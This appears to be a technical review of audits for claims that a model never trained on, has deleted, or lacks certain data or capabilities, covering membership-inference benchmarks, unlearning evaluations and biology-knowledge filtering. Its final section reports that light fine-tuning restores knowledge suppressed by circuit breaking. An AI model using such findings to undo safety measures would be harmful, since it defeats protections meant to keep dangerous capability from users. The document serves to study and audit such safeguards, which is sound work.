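A random split made before training avoids systematic date differences between members and non-members, but different documents often contain the same text. Duan and colleagues found that in the average Wikipedia passage from the Pile's test set, 32.5% of the seven-word runs also occurred in the training set. For GitHub code the figure was 76.9%. If a test flags a "non-member" when the model has seen most of its phrases, that is weak evidence of a flaw in the test.

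Dropping the non-members that overlap most with the training data, as Duan and colleagues did for their benchmark, MIMIR, creates a new difference between the groups, because it removes common text from the non-members but not from the members. On GitHub code, the bag-of-words classifier of Meeus and colleagues had an AUC of 0.51 before filtering, 0.68 after mild filtering and 0.86 after strict filtering. This may be why GitHub was the exception in the original results.

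*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets a clean split between members and non-members from existing models. The developers of Pythia removed duplicates from the whole training set, shuffled it, and saved copies of the model during training. *CheckMIABench* uses the copy saved at step 97,000, just before the end of the first pass through the data. It counts passages used before that step as members and passages scheduled for later as non-members. Because the order was random, the two groups differ only by chance.

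Four kinds of blind classifier had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split, about what guessing would give. Six membership tests, including the loss threshold, the zlib ratio and Min-K%, had AUCs of at most 0.513 on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly above 0.5.

The margin of error on these figures is about 0.025, so the tests might have a very slight ability to detect members, which the benchmark is too small to show. The result also doesn't apply to LiRA, which Wang and colleagues left out because training reference models takes too much compute. The method requires public training data, the exact training order and saved copies of the model. An auditor could use it to reject a weak test before trying that test on a closed model, but not to calibrate the test on that model.

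### Pictures and sound

Benchmarks for models that handle images and sound have the same flaw. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) trained simple classifiers on features such as image texture, with no access to any model. On the image sets of VL-MIA, a popular benchmark for models that take both images and text, the classifiers had AUCs between 0.986 and 0.999, compared with 0.74 to 0.94 for the best published tests. In one of these sets, the non-members were machine-generated images, so the classifier only had to tell generated images from real ones.

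LAION-MI's images passed the same blind check, which identified 1.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, even though its captions had failed. An audit of an image-text model therefore needs separate blind checks for the images and the text.

Passing a blind check is weaker evidence than failing one. On WikiMIA-hard, a more difficult version of the Wikipedia benchmark, the blind classifier had an AUC of 0.58 and the best published test had 0.64. The test may have scored higher because it detected some members, or because it used a clue that the blind classifier missed by only counting words.

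For audio, *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested two open models on eight datasets, using the official training recordings as members and the official test recordings as non-members. On LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read speech, membership tests had a combined AUC of 0.94 on one of the models. Blind classifiers, which don't use the model, reached 0.998 from basic acoustic features such as pitch and loudness, and separated the groups perfectly using the recordings' length, file size and word counts. On the two datasets where blind classifiers did no better than guessing, the membership tests scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

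Dong and colleagues also ran the tests on pairs of datasets that were both in the training data. For some pairs the AUC was 1.0, meaning the tests perfectly separated the two datasets even though every recording was a member. An auditor who had mislabeled one dataset as non-members would have reported perfect detection.

They argue that what the models do memorize is the link between a particular voice and particular words, because the tests' remaining advantage disappeared when they replaced the voice with a synthetic one. This is less convincing than the rest, because the clearest drops came from datasets on which a blind classifier still had an AUC above 0.6, and replacing the audio would also have removed the classifier's acoustic clues.

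In a later experiment with randomly assigned recordings, *AudioTrace* (2026) fine-tuned three audio models on the members. Blind classifiers performed close to chance, and two tests adapted from video had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.52.

### Near-copies and the meaning of "not trained on it"

A well-matched benchmark can still understate the rate of false alarms in a real dispute, because the developer may have trained on something very similar to the disputed item. Rezaei and Liu measured this on small image classifiers. They took the training images that a test had flagged most confidently and searched a separate public collection for the images that the classifier represented most similarly. The tests often flagged these images too, although they were not in the training data.

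For LiRA on one classifier, the false positive rate was 0.034% on ordinary non-members and about 1% on the lookalikes, 32 times as high. For another test, the rate rose by a factor of more than 1,800, but only to about 5%. A court told that LiRA's false positive rate was one in 3,000 would want to know that it was one in 90 for similar pictures. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests are better at showing that a model trained on a certain kind of item than at showing which particular item it trained on.

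Forensic scientists have faced the same problem. Rezaei and Liu cite research on matching bullets to guns, where the false positive rate was 0.02% when the right gun was always among the candidates and 1.5% when it might be missing.

With text, a near-copy can also produce a false negative. Duan and colleagues changed a few words in passages that were in the training data, and the tests classified the altered passages as non-members, often more confidently than real non-members. The new words were probably harder to predict, which raised the loss. If an auditor tests a slightly different edition of a document than the developer used, the result may therefore be a clear but wrong negative.

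When Shi and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the passages in WikiMIA, the average AUC of Min-K% fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. The small drop could mean that the test recognizes paraphrases of training data, but a simpler explanation is that paraphrasing doesn't change which events the passages describe, so the members were still about older events than the non-members.

Deleting a text from the training data leaves its near-copies behind, which helps explain why the retrained models of Liu and colleagues could still complete many deleted passages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated that experiment on a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, deleting every exact copy of 1,000 memorized passages. Many of the memorized passages were software licences and other standard wording, which exist in many slightly different versions.

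Developers also use different rules for what counts as the same text. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI looked for 50-character matches when it checked GPT-4's training data for exam questions, while Meta looked for eight-token matches for Llama 3.

A developer who says "we did not train on this manual" might mean that they left out the file, that they removed every passage sharing eight tokens with it, or that nothing in the training data explains the same procedure. The developer can determine whether the file or its exact wording is there by searching the training data. But neither a search nor a membership test on the original can reliably rule out a paraphrase.

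How much this matters depends on the absence claim. If the claim is that a model can't recite a novel, it concerns the novel's wording, and Liu and colleagues found that deleting near-copies as well as exact ones mostly works. If the claim is that a model lacks the knowledge in a weapons manual, training on a paraphrase may work as well as training on the original, as it did with Wei and colleagues' biographies. A developer could even have the manual rewritten, train on the new version, and truthfully deny having trained on the original.

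### Material the auditor may not hold

Calibration requires samples of the kind of material in dispute, and possessing some such material is a crime. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material, which developers, regulators and the police want to keep out of training data. Medical records raise a milder version of the problem.

*Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "unseen class" setting, in which the auditor can collect every kind of data except the kind the audit is about. A police force may hold a few samples of that kind and can run a finished test on them, but nobody can use them to build the test.

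Thaker and colleagues simulated this with harmless photographs. They trained an image classifier on all the categories in a collection, then built membership tests from data with one category left out. LiRA did about as badly as a single threshold for all pictures. If the category left out is fish, the reference models give the label "fish" almost no probability. The target was trained on fish, so it is far more confident than the reference models about every picture of a fish, whether or not that picture was in its training data. LiRA therefore can't tell which fish pictures the target was trained on.

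Quantile regression avoids reference models:

1. The auditor runs the target on pictures that they may lawfully hold and that were not in its training data, and records a score for each. Thaker and colleagues used the gap between the model's two highest raw outputs.
2. The auditor trains a second model to look at a picture and predict a high threshold, which only a small share α of similar non-members would exceed.
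3. Someone with access to the disputed picture runs both models on it, and flags it if the target's score is above the predicted threshold.

The second model learns from the "pinball" loss. For a predicted threshold q and an actual score s,

loss = (1 − α)(s − q) if s ≥ q, and α(q − s) if s < q.

If α is 1%, a threshold that is too low costs 99 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The average loss is therefore lowest when only 1% of the scores exceed the threshold. (Thaker and colleagues found this loss hard to minimize in practice, so they fitted a bell curve to the scores expected for each picture and read the threshold off that.)

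The method can work on an unseen category because the features that make a picture easy or hard to classify may be similar across categories. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs grouped into 20 broad categories, the method's power at a false positive rate of 1% averaged 3.8%, against 1.4% for LiRA. In the best category, it was 11 times LiRA's. On a text classifier built from GPT-2, the method's power was up to six times RMIA's. The gain was small on CINIC-10, another set of photographs.

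Suppose the police have 100 suspect pictures and the test flags at most one. With a power of 3.8% and independent errors, this would happen 10% of the time if the developer had used all 100, and 74% of the time if the developer had used none. The result would be useful evidence of absence, favoring it by about 7 to 1. With LiRA's power of 1.4%, the ratio would be only about 1.2 to 1. But any illegal pictures in a huge web collection are likely to be a few scattered files, not all of any given 100, and the test would usually miss a handful.

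Thaker and colleagues prove that the false positive rate carries over to new data under a certain condition. Let P be the data that the auditor holds, Q the data to be tested, and φ(x) the features that the second model extracts from a picture x. The condition is that the ratio of the two densities is a linear function of those features:

dQ/dP = ⟨φ(x), v⟩ for some fixed v.

Roughly, the auditor must be able to imitate the unseen material by giving more weight to some of their own pictures and less to others. This is impossible if the unseen material has features that appear nowhere in the auditor's data. The condition held less well on CINIC-10 than on the other photographs, which fits the small gain there. The theorem also does not cover power.

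An auditor cannot check the condition without samples of the material. Thaker and colleagues also needed such samples to report their results, because they measured the 1% false positive rate on non-members from the missing category, which a real auditor would not have. CIFAR-100 had 500 of these per category, so a 1% rate is only five pictures. The target models were classifiers, whereas much of the concern about illegal pictures is about image generators.

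### What a calibrated audit has to report

Each of these failures could have gone unnoticed in an audit that published only its verdict and a headline error rate. An auditor should also publish:

1. **Blind performance.** How well can a classifier with no access to the model separate the audit's own members from its non-members? The report should give the AUC, which would have exposed WikiMIA, and the power at the audit's own false positive rate, which is where LAION-MI failed.
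2. **A comparison of members with members.** If the test can separate two groups that the developer certainly used, as it could with the audio datasets, it is detecting their source.
3. **Error rates from a random split.** These should come from texts of the same type and age as the disputed ones, with margins of error. The threshold for the 100 copyrighted books had no old non-members behind it.
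4. **Filtering.** The auditor should list every step that removed items from one group and not the other, since this is what spoiled the GitHub part of MIMIR.
5. **False alarms on lookalikes.** For each flagged item, the auditor should find the most similar items that the developer cannot have used and report how often the test flags them.
6. **The definition of a member.** This includes the rule for matching text and the test's power on lightly edited copies, because the auditor's copy may differ from the developer's.
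7. **Missing material.** If the auditor could not hold samples of the disputed kind, they should leave out several lawful kinds in turn, rebuild the test each time, and report the worst error rates as well as the average. An 11-fold gain in one category says little about the next.

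## Audits of deleted data: claims that a memorized text or behaviour is gone

Some developers admit that they trained on a text but say they have since removed its influence. The law can require such removal. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right in some circumstances to have their data erased, but Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check* that the article does not define how to test a trained model for what remains. Deleting the file prevents the developer from using it again but does not change a model already trained on it.

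The surest remedy is exact retraining, which means training again from the same starting point without the data. This is often too expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. Developers therefore look for unlearning methods that make smaller changes to the finished model. Most of these train it further on the records to be deleted (the forget set), on the remaining training data (the retain set), or on both:

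- Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, so that the loss rises.
- Fine-tuning on the retain set relies on the model to forget whatever it no longer sees.
- SCRUB trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the deleted texts less probable than they were under the original model, using a loss that limits how hard it pushes.

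The usual claim is that the unlearned model behaves as if it had never been trained on the deleted data. Training is partly random, so retraining without that data could produce many different models, and the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one of them. It doesn't have to do badly on the deleted text. A retrained model may predict a deleted passage quite well because the passage is easy or because near-copies remain in the data. An unlearned model that predicts the passage much worse than retrained models do also fails to meet the standard, because its unusually high loss reveals the deletion.

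### Why average-case tests gave false reassurance

Many evaluations used a single classifier, trained to tell deleted records from unseen ones by the model's outputs, such as its loss. If the classifier did little better than guessing, the evaluators concluded that the model had forgotten the deleted records.

A classifier that uses only the loss can miss failed unlearning. Suppose half the deleted pictures are easy and half are hard, and models that never saw them have a loss of 1 on the easy ones and 3 on the hard ones. An unlearning method raises the loss on the easy pictures too far, to 3, and leaves the hard ones, which the model had memorized, at 1. The deleted pictures now have the same mix of losses as unseen pictures, so the classifier can do no better than guess. Yet the loss on every deleted picture is wrong, and a test that compared each picture's loss with the loss expected from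 models that never saw it would detect them all.

U-LiRA, the test that Hayes and colleagues propose, works out what to expect for each record z:

1. Draw many training sets that include z.
2. Train a model on each, then apply the developer's unlearning method to z.
3. For each training set, also train a model from scratch without z.
4. Record every model's confidence on z, converted to log(p/(1 − p)) as in LiRA. Fit one bell curve to the unlearned models and another to the retrained ones.
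5. Take the same measurement, o, on the audited model, and compute

P = N(o; μ_u, σ_u²) / [N(o; μ_u, σ_u²) + N(o; μ_r, σ_r²)],

where u stands for the unlearned models and r for the retrained ones. If P is above ½, the test concludes that the developer trained on z and then unlearned it. If unlearning works perfectly, the two curves coincide and P is always ½.

Hayes and colleagues tried this on 256 image classifiers, each trained on half of CIFAR-10. They ran unlearning on each classifier with 40 different random sets of 200 pictures, all from the same class. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best average-case test both had an accuracy of over 78%. After the two best unlearning methods, the average-case test fell below 55%, close to guessing, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The two tests ranked the methods in a similar order, so the average-case test,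 which takes less compute, may be good enough for choosing a method, but it is a poor basis for telling someone that their record is gone.

Every method also made some deleted pictures easier to detect than before. One method, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, also made nearly 70% of the retained pictures easier to detect. This is not very surprising, since extra training on the retain set can make the model memorize more of it.

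The results were no better for language models. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs and 300 written to be unlearned. The 300 were split equally among random strings, private details such as a salary, and false answers, such as that the moon is made of cheese. Of these, the false answers most resemble an unwanted behaviour. In the runs they plotted, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% on the private details and the false answers, however long the unlearning went on.

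Unlearning the random strings worked best after two passes. After that the strings became easier to detect again, and by the tenth pass they were as easy to detect as before unlearning. The model had probably learned to give any random string an abnormally high loss. Hayes and colleagues tried dropping each string from the procedure once its probability had fallen to the level expected of an unseen string, but the probability often kept falling because other strings were still being unlearned. Even then, U-LiRA's accuracy was over 75%.

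U-LiRA can also fail. It usually identified one deleted picture with high confidence, but gave the wrong answer for that picture on ten of 100 audited models that differed only in the order of their training data. The bell curves it uses to model scores can also fit badly if an unlearning method splits the scores into two clusters.

### Which records, compared with what

Unlearning can change a model's predictions on all data, including data it was never trained on. U-LiRA does not account for this when it compares unlearned models with retrained ones. The audited model's predictions on a record that the developer never used may look unusual just because the developer unlearned something else.

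Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, therefore split the question in two. Their method, RULI, trains models that learned z and then unlearned it, and compares them with two other groups:

- To measure privacy leakage, it uses models that never trained on z but did unlearn other records. If it can tell the groups apart, an outsider could discover that z was once in the training data.
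- To measure efficacy, it uses models that never trained on z and never unlearned anything. If it can tell these apart, unlearning has not reproduced exact retraining.

The table gives each test's power at a 1% false positive rate on CIFAR-10. The "sparse" method removes the model's smallest weights and then fine-tunes the model on the retain set.

| Unlearning method | Leakage test | Efficacy test |
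|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1.4% | 23.3% |
| SCRUB | 11.8% | 8.8% |

An outsider could hardly tell which records the sparse method had deleted, so the resulting model would pass most membership audits. But it behaved quite differently on those records from a model that had never seen them, and the developer's claim implies there should be no such difference.

The choice of records mattered more than the choice of test. Naderloui and colleagues used LiRA to find 600 pictures that were easy to detect as members and 600 that were hard, deleted pictures from both groups together, and then tested only the easy ones. On SCRUB, this change alone raised U-LiRA's power from 1.1% to 8.6%. Also replacing U-LiRA with RULI raised it only to 11.8%. An audit of randomly chosen deletions mostly tests records that barely affected the model.

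In the same experiments, unlearning did damage that average accuracy doesn't show. The unlearned CIFAR-10 models still classified 94% to 98% of the retain set correctly, but they averaged 65% on its most heavily memorized pictures, compared with 96% for a retrained model.

RULI also worked on two small language models that had memorized seven-token sequences, and its power reached 54% at a 1% false positive rate. Naderloui and colleagues say this kind of per-record test may be impractical for production-scale models because it needs so many training runs.

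### Testing the comparison first

Gulati and Wunder studied what happens when the comparison is wrong. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 texts at a time, then treated 200 of them as the forget set. The texts came from either ArxivMIA, a benchmark of scientific abstracts, or BookMIA. The membership score was the model's loss on a text divided by its loss before fine-tuning, which adjusts for the text's difficulty.

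**Stage 1** checked the comparison group. For each pairing of model and benchmark, they retrained the model without the 200 texts, using three random seeds. They then calculated how well the score separated those 200 texts from 300 that the benchmark labelled as non-members. The retrained model had not been fine-tuned on either group, so the AUC should have been about 0.5. They had decided in advance to accept anything from 0.45 to 0.55.

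| Benchmark | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

A model that had never been fine-tuned on the deleted texts had an AUC of 0.122. This is as far from chance (0.5) as 0.878, so an auditor who saw it on an unlearned model would conclude that the deletion had failed.

BookMIA's labels are a problem here because they describe a model's original training, while the deletion concerned the fine-tuning. All 1,000 fine-tuning texts came from the books labelled as members, and the comparison texts came from the books published in 2023. Fine-tuning on 800 excerpts from the member books probably made the model better at predicting other excerpts from the member books, including the 200 left out.

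To check this, Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison texts with unused excerpts from the same pool as the deleted ones. The AUC for Qwen rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They ran this test afterwards and on only one of the two models, so it is good evidence about that case but weaker evidence about BookMIA in general. Comparing the two BookMIA groups before any fine-tuning takes less compute but would not have revealed the problem, because their AUC was then about 0.46, almost the same as on ArxivMIA.

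**Stage 2: measure how much models change when nobody deletes anything.** The audit expresses a change in loss as a fraction of the change that exact retraining causes on the forget set:

shift(P) = [loss on P after unlearning − loss on P before] / [loss on the forget set after exact retraining − loss on the forget set before],

where P is either the forget set or the retain set. Suppose the fine-tuned model has a loss of 2.0 on the deleted texts, the retrained model has 2.5 and the unlearned model has 2.4. The shift on the forget set is then 0.8.

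Gulati and Wunder measured the shift on the forget set for three controls, none of which used an unlearning method:

| Control | ArxivMIA | BookMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, new random seed | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Routine update with 200 new texts | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Exact retraining, then the routine update | 0.911 | 0.947 |

Randomness in training had little effect, but an ordinary update produced up to 13% of the change that a real deletion would have caused. A small shift is therefore weak evidence that the developer deleted anything.

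**Stage 3: judge each unlearned model.** A model passes only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The AUC between deleted and comparison texts is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The shift is at least 0.5 on the forget set and no more than 0.2 in either direction on the retain set.
- Perplexity has risen by no more than 10% on the retain set or on separate test texts.
- Training finished without numerical failure.

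If the loss on the retain set also rose by 0.2 in the example above, the shift on that set would be 0.4. The model would then fail, even though it had moved most of the way towards the retrained model on the deleted texts. The conditions apply to each training run separately, because an average over three runs can look acceptable even when none of the three models is.

On ArxivMIA with Llama, exact retraining passed in all three runs. Three unlearning methods failed at every tested setting: gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, NPO combined with the same training, and SCRUB. Weak settings of gradient ascent changed the model too little, and strong ones damaged it. In one series of seven settings, four had an average AUC inside the accepted range, so they would have passed if judged by a membership test alone. But those four settings had ruined the model, multiplying its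 perplexity on the retain set by between 13 and 49 million.

One gentler setting met the shift and perplexity conditions on average across its three models, but only one of those models met both, and none met the membership condition.

**Stage 4: allow for how rare deletions are.** This stage is for tests that pick out individual deleted records. The best of these tests had AUCs above 0.99 at telling deleted from retained texts after exact retraining. But Gulati and Wunder calculate that if only one record had been deleted for every 100 retained, between 37% and 79% of the records flagged as deleted would actually have been deleted.

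The results cover two small models, one lightweight form of fine-tuning and a limited set of settings, so they do not show that these unlearning methods never work. The thresholds are also practical choices, not derived from statistical theory. A more important limit for absence claims is that the deleted texts were chosen from those labelled as likely members of the models' original training data. Even a perfect deletion from the fine-tuning data would not undo that earlier exposure, so an auditor could certify that the fine-tuning copy of a book was gone while the model still retained content from the book.

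### Three explanations for a score near 0.5

A membership score near chance after unlearning can come from real forgetting, from general damage to the model, or from a comparison group that was wrong to begin with. The controls above help to tell them apart:

| Explanation | Exactly retrained model's AUC on the same comparison | Loss on deleted data | Loss on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real forgetting | About 0.5 | Close to the retrained model's | Almost unchanged |
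| General damage | About 0.5 | Often far above the retrained model's | Also much higher |
| Wrong comparison group | Far from 0.5 | May be above or below the retrained model's | May be normal |

A wrong comparison group can hide a failed deletion as well as cause a false alarm. Suppose the comparison texts are easier to predict than the deleted ones, so that a properly retrained model would have an AUC of 0.3. If the original model had an AUC of 0.9, partial deletion could lower it to 0.5, and the auditor would pass the model.

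The explanations can also overlap. In the repaired BookMIA comparison, the model trained with an aggressive gradient-ascent setting had an AUC of 0.501, closer to 0.5 than the retrained model's 0.523. The gradient-ascent model had collapsed in two of the three runs and failed the perplexity condition in all three.

### Deleted records as a third kind of data

An ordinary membership test learns to separate members from non-members, but a deleted record may resemble neither. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that a failed membership test therefore does not imply forgetting. They derive a limit on the test's error when auditors apply it to deleted data:

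error ≤ error on the test's own examples + sampling error + √(D/2),

where D measures how far the data used to build the test differs from the deleted data. The last term is absent when the test is used on the kind of data it was built for. This is only an upper limit, so a large D permits a large error without forcing one. The inequality gives a reason to distrust a negative result, but it does not show how often such results are wrong.

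SMI, their alternative, makes no decision about individual records. It looks at the model's internal features for the whole forget set and treats them as a mixture:

deleted ≈ (1 − ρ) · members + ρ · non-members.

The estimate of ρ is the share of the forget set that looks like unseen data. If a single feature averages 0 for members and 10 for non-members, a forget set averaging 9 would suggest a ρ of about 0.9. The real method, which needs no reference models, also matches the spread of the features or compares the two distributions more flexibly.

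Sun and colleagues first ran the test on exactly retrained image classifiers, where it should have classified 100% of the deleted pictures as non-members. It classified between 80% and 94% of them that way. Some established tests did much worse. On one retrained model, RMIA classified only 15% of the deleted pictures as non-members, which would have looked like a severe failure to delete.

The more flexible version of SMI gave forgetting rates of 90% to 94% on retrained models, 62% to 78% after SCRUB, and 55% to 69% after fine-tuning on the retain set. These figures should be compared with each other, because an auditor who reported "78% forgotten" without the retrained models' figures would make SCRUB look worse than it was.

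SMI needs about 20 deleted examples per class, and the published trials cover only image classifiers. It also assumes that deleted data lies between members and non-members, which fails if unlearning pushes the data outside that range. When Sun and colleagues faked unlearning with misleading inputs, the method returned an impossible value for ρ, which would at least warn an auditor that something was wrong.

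### Methods with guarantees and methods without

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee, based on the ε of differential privacy, that the unlearned model is hard to distinguish from one produced using only the retain set. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test such guarantees by trying to prove that ε is larger than the developer says:

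1. Divide the candidate data into batches and choose half of them at random.
2. Train a model on the chosen batches and the retain set, then unlearn the chosen batches.
3. Using only the unlearned model's outputs, guess which batches it had trained on, with the option of making no guess on uncertain ones.
4. Repeat this many times, and turn the average number of right guesses into a lower bound on ε.

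If unlearning works, it should make no difference which half the model started with. Each unlearned model is within ε of the same retrained reference, so any two of them are within 2ε of each other. The auditor therefore calculates a bound on 2ε and halves it to get a bound on ε.

The table shows some of the lower bounds, using a random choice of data to forget for the photographs.

| Unlearning method | Guarantee | Photographs (CIFAR-100) | Shakespeare's plays |
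|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping | Yes | About 0 | Not tested |
| Hessian-based update | Only for convex models | 142.5 | 4.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | None | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | None | 79.5 | 0.17 |

Rewind-to-delete, another method with a guarantee, also gave small bounds. The Hessian-based update's guarantee holds only for convex models, and the neural network in the test was not convex, so a developer could quote the theorem accurately and still be wrong about the model.

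The figures exaggerate the gap between the two groups. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 4,500 single-picture batches for the methods without guarantees, but six batches of 750 pictures for model clipping, because larger batches influence the model more and so are easier to detect. With six batches and 100 runs, their formula gives a bound of only about 3.2 even if every guess is right, so the audit could not have returned a figure like 80 for model clipping, however badly the method had worked. Still, the near-zero result means the guesses were little better than chance.

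As with other audits of ε, a small lower bound does not prove forgetting. The lower bound for model clipping was about zero even when the method's settings guaranteed only that ε was below 100,000, which is no protection. The lower bound of 0.17 for gradient ascent on Shakespeare is no better evidence of forgetting, since that method has no guarantee and did very badly on photographs.

### Detecting the deletion itself

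An auditor with copies of the model from before and after unlearning can often identify exactly which records the developer removed. The simplest method is to look for the records whose loss rose most. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, this was one of the two best tests, and the other needed the model's weights and more computation.

Access to the model from both before and after a deletion is reasonable for a regulator but dangerous for anyone else to have. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) reports that someone with both sets of weights could reconstruct deleted texts with over 80% accuracy, and that the losses alone were enough to tell which texts had been deleted. A person who asks a company to delete an embarrassing record may therefore draw attention to it if the company leaves the old version of the model online.

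*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning can also reduce privacy for people whose data is retained. After exact retraining on CIFAR-10, an older membership test flagged 91% of the retained pictures as members, up from 80%. The paper does not give false positive rates for that comparison, so part of the rise could come from the test flagging more pictures in general, whether or not they were members.

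Sometimes the model from after unlearning is enough. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, developed a test called FUMA for a model that has unlearned a particular question and its answer. The auditor gets a list of candidate questions, without the answers, and has to pick out the unlearned one. An earlier version of the paper, *FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues), describes how this worked on Llama-2 7B with five candidates, where guessing is right 20% of the time:

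| What the auditor uses | Correct first choice (candidates on the same topic) |
|---|---|
| Loss on the question | 15% |
| GPT-4's reading of the model's answers | 23% |
| Size of the gradient | 35% |
| Gradient in the add-on layers relative to the other layers | 99% |

The gradient is the change to the weights that one more training step on the question would make. Unlearning by gradient ascent tends to leave an unusually large gradient for the deleted question. The best test also relies on the developers of these models having unlearned with LoRA, which puts all the changes into a small add-on. Even without a list of candidates, a search by topic and then by question found the deleted question among 2,878 possibilities 90% of the time.

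These conditions favoured the auditor, because the unlearning ran for 600 passes over a single question and the auditor could see which layers belonged to the add-on. Merging the add-on into the main weights would presumably defeat the 99% test, leaving only the much weaker ones. An auditor limited to the model's outputs did little better than guessing.

A hit from FUMA would contradict a developer's claim that the model behaves as if it had never seen the text. It would not contradict the weaker claim that the model can no longer recite the text, since Mou and colleagues could identify questions that the model no longer answered correctly. A hit also would not prove that the developer ever trained on the text, because a cautious developer might run an unlearning method on a banned document without knowing whether it was in the training data.

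## Removed knowledge: claims that a capability is absent

Deletion audits test whether one text still affects a model. A claim that a model lacks a capability is much broader. Developers who say that a model has no useful knowledge of biological weapons usually mean that they kept the relevant documents out of the training data (filtering) or suppressed the knowledge afterwards (unlearning). A membership test can support such a claim only if a model trained without the documents also lacks the capability. Researchers have checked this by training models with and without such documents.

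### Four combinations of membership and capability

Membership and capability often go together, but either can occur without the other:

| | The model has the capability | The model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on the documents | A model trained on unfiltered data answers questions about dangerous biology | A model learns biology in a reserved set of parameters, which the developer then erases |
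| The developer did not train on the documents | A model trained on filtered data answers the questions when the prompt contains the relevant passage | The same model, without the passage, does no better than guessing |

Three of these examples come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The example of erased parameters comes from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), whose method confines what a model learns about an unwanted subject to a dedicated part of the network, which the developer can later delete. On a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. A claim that the biology articles were in the training data would be true of this model but a bad guide to what it knows.

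*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models on filtered data and mixed in steps of gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. It then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At a billion parameters, the suppressed model needed over 20 times as much as a model trained with filtering alone. Gradient ascent needs examples of the unwanted text, so a developer who used this method could not truthfully say "we never used these documents", even though the resulting model would be further from the capability than one trained with filtering alone.

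In the table's example of capability without membership, the knowledge comes from the prompt, but it can also be in the model's parameters. Wei and colleagues' models could supply personal details after training only on paraphrases of the biographies, and Moonshot's model kept much of its hacking skill after the company removed hacking data.

### What filtering achieved

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in how the training data was filtered. The strong filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms associated with dangerous biology. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the suspect documents in the final stage and let about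 half of them back in.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing, so they made two stricter versions. One leaves out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other presents each answer separately and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability.

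| Training data | Options shown together | Options shown separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Scores on MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects, hardly changed (last column). The effect on biology depends a lot on the format of the questions. The strong filter lowered the model's score to the level of guessing when the options were shown separately, but when they were shown together, the filtered model kept 58% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

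Some of that remaining advantage may come from skill at taking tests. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on machine-written biology documents full of errors, hoping to lower their scores further, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, since false statements should not teach them the right answers. A score of 35% is therefore ambiguous evidence about what a model knows.

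O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the scientific papers behind the questions, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Every model improved, but the filtered ones still scored below the original unfiltered model.

EleutherAI ran the same attack on models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Before the attack, circuit breaking had worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better when the options were shown together. But *Deep Ignorance*, the group's own summary of the work, reports that a small amount of fine-tuning returned these models to the unfiltered model's level. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also broke the protection, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

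An auditor has good reason to care about training data, because two models can get similar scores on a capability test even if one never learned the material and the other could use it after a little fine-tuning.

The developers' public statement was stronger than their results. Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", but its scores did rise with further training. EleutherAI is more careful and says it does not expect filtering to withstand fine-tuning on an arbitrary amount of good data. The developers hope such data is hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and document collections cost over $200,000 to make, whereas a few thousand more steps of fine-tuning cost very little.

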